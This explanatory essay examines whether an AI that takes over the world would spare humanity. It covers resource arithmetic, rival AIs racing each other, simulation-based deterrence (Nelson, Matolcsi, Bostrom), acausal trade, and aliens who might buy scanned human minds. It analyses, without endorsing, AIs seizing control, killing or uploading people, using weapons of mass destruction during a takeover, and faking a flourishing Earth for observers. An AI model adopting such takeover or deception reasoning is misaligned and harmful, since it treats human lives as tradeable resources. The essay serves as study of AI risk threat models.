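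In the same discussion, a reader estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead perform about 10³⁹ computing operations, as many as all existing computers would perform in 3 billion years. The reader concluded that no AI would keep people in physical form. But the estimate allows each person 100 times their own weight in matter. For eight billion people, that is about one part in 100 billion of the Earth's mass, or 10⁻³⁸ of the matter and energy in the affectable universe. The loss would seem enormous to an AI that counted operations but negligible to one that measured it as a fraction of all available resources.

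### When several AIs compete

An AI loses little by waiting a month only if nobody else gains from the delay. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the AIs move a few days faster, they gain almost nothing in total, but one that gets a few days ahead of the rest may end up with a much larger share of the resources.

Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month, and that they eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for t months to protect people and the other does not, its share falls from a half to

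1/(1 + 2ᵗ)

The table compares what it loses with the combined loss if both pause.

| Length of the pause | Combined loss if both pause | Loss to one AI if only it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 × 10⁻¹² of the total | 1.7 percentage points |
| 1 month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total | 17 percentage points |
| 6 months | 10⁻¹⁰ of the total | 48 percentage points |

An AI that pauses alone for a month loses about a sixth of everything within reach, ten billion times the combined loss if it and its rival both pause. Pausing alone might not save anyone, because the rival could still wreck the planet. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of all resources would never pause alone, but if the two could make a binding agreement, it could easily compensate its rival for pausing too. It would then be enough for one AI to care slightly about human survival, whereas people might die without an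 agreement even if both AIs cared.

Readers of Soares's essay disagreed about whether AIs could make such agreements. One argued that several AIs could divide the universe between them and leave people out of the negotiations. Another replied that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons that apply to machines as well as people. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition would add little to what an AI gives up by sparing people, but nobody could use a rival AI's preferences to protect them.

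The penalty for caring would be much smaller once the probes had left. Suppose two civilisations set out from neighbouring stars, and one loads its probes with extra instructions that slow them by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, its probes are a hundredth of a light-year behind. The accessible universe does not extend much further, so the slower civilisation loses practically nothing. But if unclaimed galaxies stretched for a trillion trillion light-years in every direction, it would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would surround it.

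A small delay could matter more to two AIs that started from the same planet, because they would be racing for the same galaxies. At close to the speed of light, an AI that trailed by a hundredth of a light-year would arrive about four days late, and if the first to arrive always kept the galaxy, the slower AI could lose every one. But collisions with dust and differences in route would probably vary the arrival times by far more than four days, in which case each AI would win about half the galaxies.

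Acting on a slight preference sets an AI back most during the first months of industrial growth, when a delay of a few days can still compound. An AI that wanted paperclips, or happy people in general, could avoid this setback by expanding as fast as its rivals and making the paperclips or people afterwards. If it wanted the people who are alive now to survive, it would have to protect them while it was still competing with those rivals.

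## Reasons to spare the Earth for the sake of later gains

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if doing so slightly increased the resources it could expect to acquire later. If sparing the Earth delayed the AI by a month, it would have to improve the AI's prospects by only about one part in 60 billion to be worthwhile. The improvement might come from the makers of a simulation, from aliens, from distant agents that reason as the AI does, or from what the AI could learn by studying people.

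### An AI that cannot tell whether its world is real

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list a way to deter a future hostile AI. He imagined a machine about to turn the Earth into computers to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. People could promise in advance that if they built a friendly AI instead, they would have it re-create the hostile one in a simulation, with the same beliefs and observations. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared the Earth, and switch it off if it didn't. A real hostile AI that had read the promise could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy.

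Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) compares this with a case the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2004. Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson thought his own plan had a small but not negligible chance of working.

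Bostrom named the effect "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*. A young AI uses only a small part of one planet's resources, so an advanced civilisation could simulate a great many of them with a small share of its own. An AI that wants 45 virtual paperclips can have them in a simulation as easily as in reality, so it might behave as it thinks the simulators want, even if it could take over the world. Bostrom expected an AI with linear utility to largely ignore the possibility that it was in a simulation, because it could make far more paperclips in a real universe. Even a one-in-a-million chance that its world was real would be worth 10²¹ Earths to it.

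### Ten planets for one

A reward outside the simulation could interest the linear agent too. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed that if humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When a hostile AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators test it. To pass, it must prevent rival AIs without otherwise harming people, then rewrite its own program so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at best a computer to run on.

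The AI has to rewrite itself before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. After that it may expand as it likes. If its world turns out to be real, it still cannot harm the people on Earth.

Let q be the chance that the AI is in such a simulation. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets in the simulation and loses one in reality, so it should spare the Earth if

10q > 1 − q

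or in other words if q is greater than 1/11.

But the Earth's matter is a small part of what a patient AI would give up. Waiting a month would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than 10¹⁶ Earths. Gaining ten planets later would make up for this only if the AI thought the chance that its world was real was less than one in 10¹⁵.

Matolcsi answers that the AI may have to wait anyway, because it needs to be sure its successors and probes will stay loyal before it launches them, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. If sparing people would still delay it, he says, the simulators should find out how much it expects to lose and offer considerably more. Any expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have reached us already. Even with such rivals, he estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100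 million of the resources within reach. He thinks people would willingly put a ten-millionth of everything they owned towards such payments.

| What the AI loses in reality | What it gains in the simulation | Chance of a rewarding simulation required |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 1 in 11 |
| A month | Ten planets | All but 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| A month | One galaxy | 1 in 5 |
| A month | A ten-millionth of the affectable universe, or 2,000 galaxies | 1 in 8,000 |
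| A year, with aliens approaching | A ten-millionth of everything within reach | 1 in 11 |

### Whether enough worlds succeed

The chance that an AI is in a simulation depends partly on how many civilisations survive to run one. Let s be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed in building a friendly AI. Suppose each of them runs N simulations and pays out a share g of its resources in each. Let δ be the share that a real hostile AI would lose by sparing people. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the real or simulated ones, and all the civilisations have equal resources, it should spare people when

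s × N × g > (1 − s) × δ

N and g appear only as a product, which is the total share of its resources that each successful civilisation gives away. For an AI with linear utility, a million simulations that give ten planets each are therefore equivalent to one that gives ten million. Matolcsi accepts this but prefers many simulations, in case the first AI to take over is not a strict maximiser. To make up for a month's delay, each successful civilisation has to give away slightly more than a 60-billionth of its resources if half of all civilisations succeed, and less than two billionths if 1 per cent do.

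Soares had argued against hopes of this kind in a 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and he replied to this version in comments. He objects, among other things, that s may be far smaller than people's uncertainty suggests. He explains this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success need not think that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of branches. It may succeed in nearly all of them or fail in nearly all of them, and we don't know which.

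If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches could provide at most about one star for each unsuccessful branch, even by giving up everything they had. By the formula, this would still compensate for the loss of the Earth's matter thousands of times over, but it would make up for only about four microseconds of delay.

Matolcsi replied that the simulators could come from branches that split from ours well before the last moment, such as a civilisation that diverged 200 years ago but had similar doubts about its own AI and made a similar promise. He also thinks the odds are higher than one in 2⁷⁵, because chance events such as a war or an illness make so much difference over a few years. Soares answered that branches which split off earlier would also have many more failed civilisations to rescue. If one in a billion succeeded and each gave up a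 ten-millionth of its resources, those resources would make up for a delay of about 16 seconds.

Soares withdrew his argument that the successful civilisations would waste most of the resources they offered because they could not tell which failed civilisations had really existed. After he and Matolcsi tried to agree the terms of a bet that Matolcsi had proposed, Soares accepted that the simulators could wait until life evolved somewhere in their own territory and was about to launch a hostile AI, and then test that AI.

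Because nobody knows s, the objection shows only that the scheme would fail if humanity never had much chance of success.

### Whether the winners would pay

Even a successful civilisation might prefer to use its planets for something else. Soares guesses that one large universe full of people is more than twice as good as two universes half its size. On that view, giving up galaxies in one branch to save people in another is a bad trade. Matolcsi replies that the trade does not need everyone's support. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it.

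One reader doubted that people today can bind their distant future selves, who will have survived and may no longer feel the same fear. Such a promise might be like a child's vow to spend all their adult income on comics. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of their later wealth on comics would usually do so. Another reader pointed out that the young AI won't know whether the winners will keep their word either, and expected it to put the chance at one half. The promised ten planets are then worth five on average, and the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

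### Whether the AI would see through it

Soares argued that people with present technology could not convince a superintelligence that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but expects a civilisation with galaxies' worth of computing power to do much better. If necessary, it could let life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky. It could also make some simulated universes smaller than ours, so that the AI would suspect a much larger one outside.

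Proof that one layer is real might not be enough either. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI is probably inside a test with an unknown number of levels, so an AI that escaped one simulation could still be inside another. Like Matolcsi's essay, it is also meant to give a future AI evidence that people would want to run such tests.

Timing seems a more serious problem. To pass the test, the AI must find a way to bind itself and all its successors for a billion years while it still knows too little to tell whether its world is real. This is a very difficult engineering problem, and an AI that can solve it may well be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. It could still choose not to look, since Matolcsi would count an attempt to test the simulation as a failure, but it would have to make that choice before it knew much about the odds.

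Nelson listed other ways an AI could be immune. It might destroy the world before it considered the question, or its programmers might have given it an axiom that its world is real. It might also have a goal that refers only to things outside any simulation, or one that forbids it to respond to rewards and punishments.

### Simulators who want the opposite

The AI cannot ask its simulators what they want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to people. They might be testing how efficiently an AI can use a planet, or they might prefer ruthless AIs. If a reward for sparing people and an equal reward for killing them are equally likely, the two rewards cancel out, and the AI should do what is best for it if it is not in a simulation.

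However, the AI does not need to be confident about its simulators' wishes. If both kinds of simulator would reward it with 2,000 galaxies and neither kind is very likely, a month's delay is worthwhile when the first kind is more likely than the second by at least about 0.0125 percentage points. The choice therefore depends on whether anything makes one kind more likely than the other.

A civilisation that feared its own AI has a reason to reward other AIs for sparing people like itself, while it is harder to think of anyone who would gain by rewarding them for killing. Matolcsi also doubts that many other explanations for a simulation of our period are as likely as a successful humanity running it. But a test of efficiency could reward killing even if nobody wanted the killing, because an AI that used every resource would score slightly higher.

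A reader suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations and reward the copies that pursued their goals without regard for people. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, but that the AI would have to offer more than humanity did, and would be reluctant to because some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. Also, if the AI were a paperclip maximiser, any planets it offered its copies would become paperclips anyway, so a copy with linear utility would gain nothing by earning them.

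That answer does not work for an AI that wants to survive. Such an AI could conquer the universe and then grant a long life to every simulated copy of its younger self that did the same. Matolcsi admits he does not know how to reason about this strategy.

The motives seem to favour restraint overall, but it is hard to say by how much. An AI that acted on very small differences between such guesses could also be exploited by anyone who promised it a large enough reward, as in Pascal's mugging.

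### Aliens who judge or buy

An AI that was certain its world was real might still expect to meet other civilisations. They might refuse to trade with an AI that had killed its makers, or attack it as a threat. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting aliens strong enough to take half of what it owns. If sparing people lowered the chance that these aliens would attack by one in a million, it would raise the AI's expected holdings by five parts in a billion, enough to make up for a delay of 25 years.

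In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that humanity probably lives among much more powerful beings, such as galactic civilisations, simulators or superintelligences, whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. If these beings have norms for treating weaker ones, a new AI would have reason to follow those norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike.

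The aliens would also have to know how the AI had treated people. An AI that could fake a flourishing Earth for visitors might need fewer resources to do so than to keep a real one. The aliens might themselves be AIs that had killed their makers and saw nothing wrong with it. Still, killing everyone is irreversible, so an AI that did not know what the aliens would want could prefer to wait until it knew more.

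Soares thinks a sale is more likely. The AI could store scans of people's brains in case it met aliens willing to buy them. Greenblatt suggested that uploading people would take a trillionth of the AI's resources. If scanning and storage took the same share, and the chance of a sale were one in a thousand, storing the scans would be worthwhile at any price above a billionth of those resources, or 20 galaxies. If scanning took much less, a much lower price could be enough.

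Soares also argues that Matolcsi's plan amounts to the same thing when the simulators test an AI that arose in their own territory. They could introduce themselves, buy the people for one star and then add a second, instead of hiding and later giving two stars for one. He expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because the buyers could want people for many reasons. Some might be kind, but the AI would have no reason to prefer a kind buyer to a richer one.

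### Bargains without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction. A friendly AI in one branch might make paperclips on some of its planets because it predicts that a paperclip maximiser in another branch will spare the people there in return. Matolcsi regards this as essentially his own proposal without the simulations, and the friendly AI has to give up just as much.

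Whether an AI would take part depends on its decision theory. A causal decision theorist considers only the effects of its action. If it is sure that its world is real, it refuses, because nothing it does can cause a distant agent to give anything in return. An evidential decision theorist also considers what its action is evidence for, and may spare people because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are keeping the bargain. A functional decision theorist chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents' predictions of it.

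In his essay, Soares mainly warns against assuming that such agents are kind to one another. They cooperate only when this gets them more of what they want. If two paperclip maximisers reason alike, each may learn from its own restraint that the other is restrained too, but neither gets any more paperclips unless someone gives them something in return for restraint. He also argues that nobody can obtain half a universe by offering less than half in exchange. Matolcsi agrees, so he asks for one planet and offers more than a planet in return.

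Other AIs could make offers too. In the comments, Soares imagined an AI that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its own last planet into staples. People would have to outbid that AI, and saving lives would not make their offer worth any more to the paperclip maximiser.

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considered designing an AI with such bargains in mind. He presented this as less ideal than giving an AI the right values directly, but said it might be easier to carry out. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Value porosity* described the approach as a creative use of acausal trade, for a time when nobody was confident of ensuring a good outcome.

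### Keeping people to study

An AI might also want to learn how evolved creatures think, perhaps because it expects to bargain with some or suspects that some are simulating it. People would be the best examples it had, and it could not easily re-create them without a record.

Curiosity gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to keep information, which requires much less than keeping people alive and free. Once an AI had detailed scans of people, it might learn very little more by keeping the originals alive. *Superintelligence* describes an AI that runs trillions of conscious simulations of human minds to improve its understanding of psychology, and destroys them once it can learn nothing more from them. Curiosity could therefore lead to far more suffering than indifference would.

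### Which agents these reasons would move

Agents with bounded utility are the easiest to persuade. For example, an agent with exponential utility and k = 10 Earths might be certain to reach its maximum utility if its world is real. A delay would then lose it almost no utility, while ten planets in a simulation would give it 63 per cent of the maximum. Even if sparing people added a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the agent would spare them if it thought the chance of being in a simulation that rewards this was above about 1 in 630,000. Splitting a reward among more simulations also makes such an agent easier to persuade, since each copy needs only a modest amount.

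Matolcsi thinks people could ask for much more from an AI that only wants to survive. In his scheme, an AI in a simulated test is certain to survive if it hands power to a friendly successor. It has a 50 per cent chance if it merely spares people, and at most 25 per cent if it harms them. If handing over power in reality would make the AI one percentage point less likely to survive than sparing people would, it should still hand over power when it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 2 per cent.

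Patience strengthens the reason based on aliens and weakens the one based on simulators. If the nearest expanding aliens are 100 million light-years away and both sides travel at close to the speed of light, they meet in about 50 million years. At a discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year, gains from that meeting are worth about 10⁻²⁶⁰ of their undiscounted value, so aliens would influence only an extremely patient AI. A simulator can reward the AI as soon as the test is over. For an AI that discounts at 1 per cent a year, all the stars it could hope to reach may be worth about as much as 100,000 stars today, and a month's delay loses it the equivalent of about 84. An immediate reward of 1,000 stars would make up for that delay if the AI thought the chance of a rewarding simulation was above about 8 per cent.

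The possibility that it is in a simulation can influence even a causal decision theorist, because if its world is simulated, sparing people causes the payment. But if it later learns that its world is real, it will want to break the deal, so its promise is useful only if it has already bound itself to keep it. A functional decision theorist might keep the deal without binding itself, for the sake of what it gains in the worlds where someone pays.

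### Free people or stored copies

What survives depends on what the other party rewards. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, fewer if it killed some of them, but at least two if it permanently left some population alive and free. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone but ran conscious uploads of them, and up to ten extra for improving life on Earth in ways its inhabitants accepted.

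Suppose uploading people uses almost none of the AI's resources, while leaving them free on Earth means giving up one planet. Suppose also that in a rewarding simulation, the AI ends up with eight more planets if it leaves them free than if it uploads them. It then leaves them free only if the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1/9, and otherwise uploads them. If leaving them free also delayed the AI by a month, the difference between the two rewards would have to be larger to make up for the delay.

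These reasons would do little to protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they made its victory more likely, because the deduction for the people it killed would be negligible compared with a better chance of controlling the galaxies. It would have no reason to attack places that could not affect the outcome, and he gives Papua New Guinea as an example.
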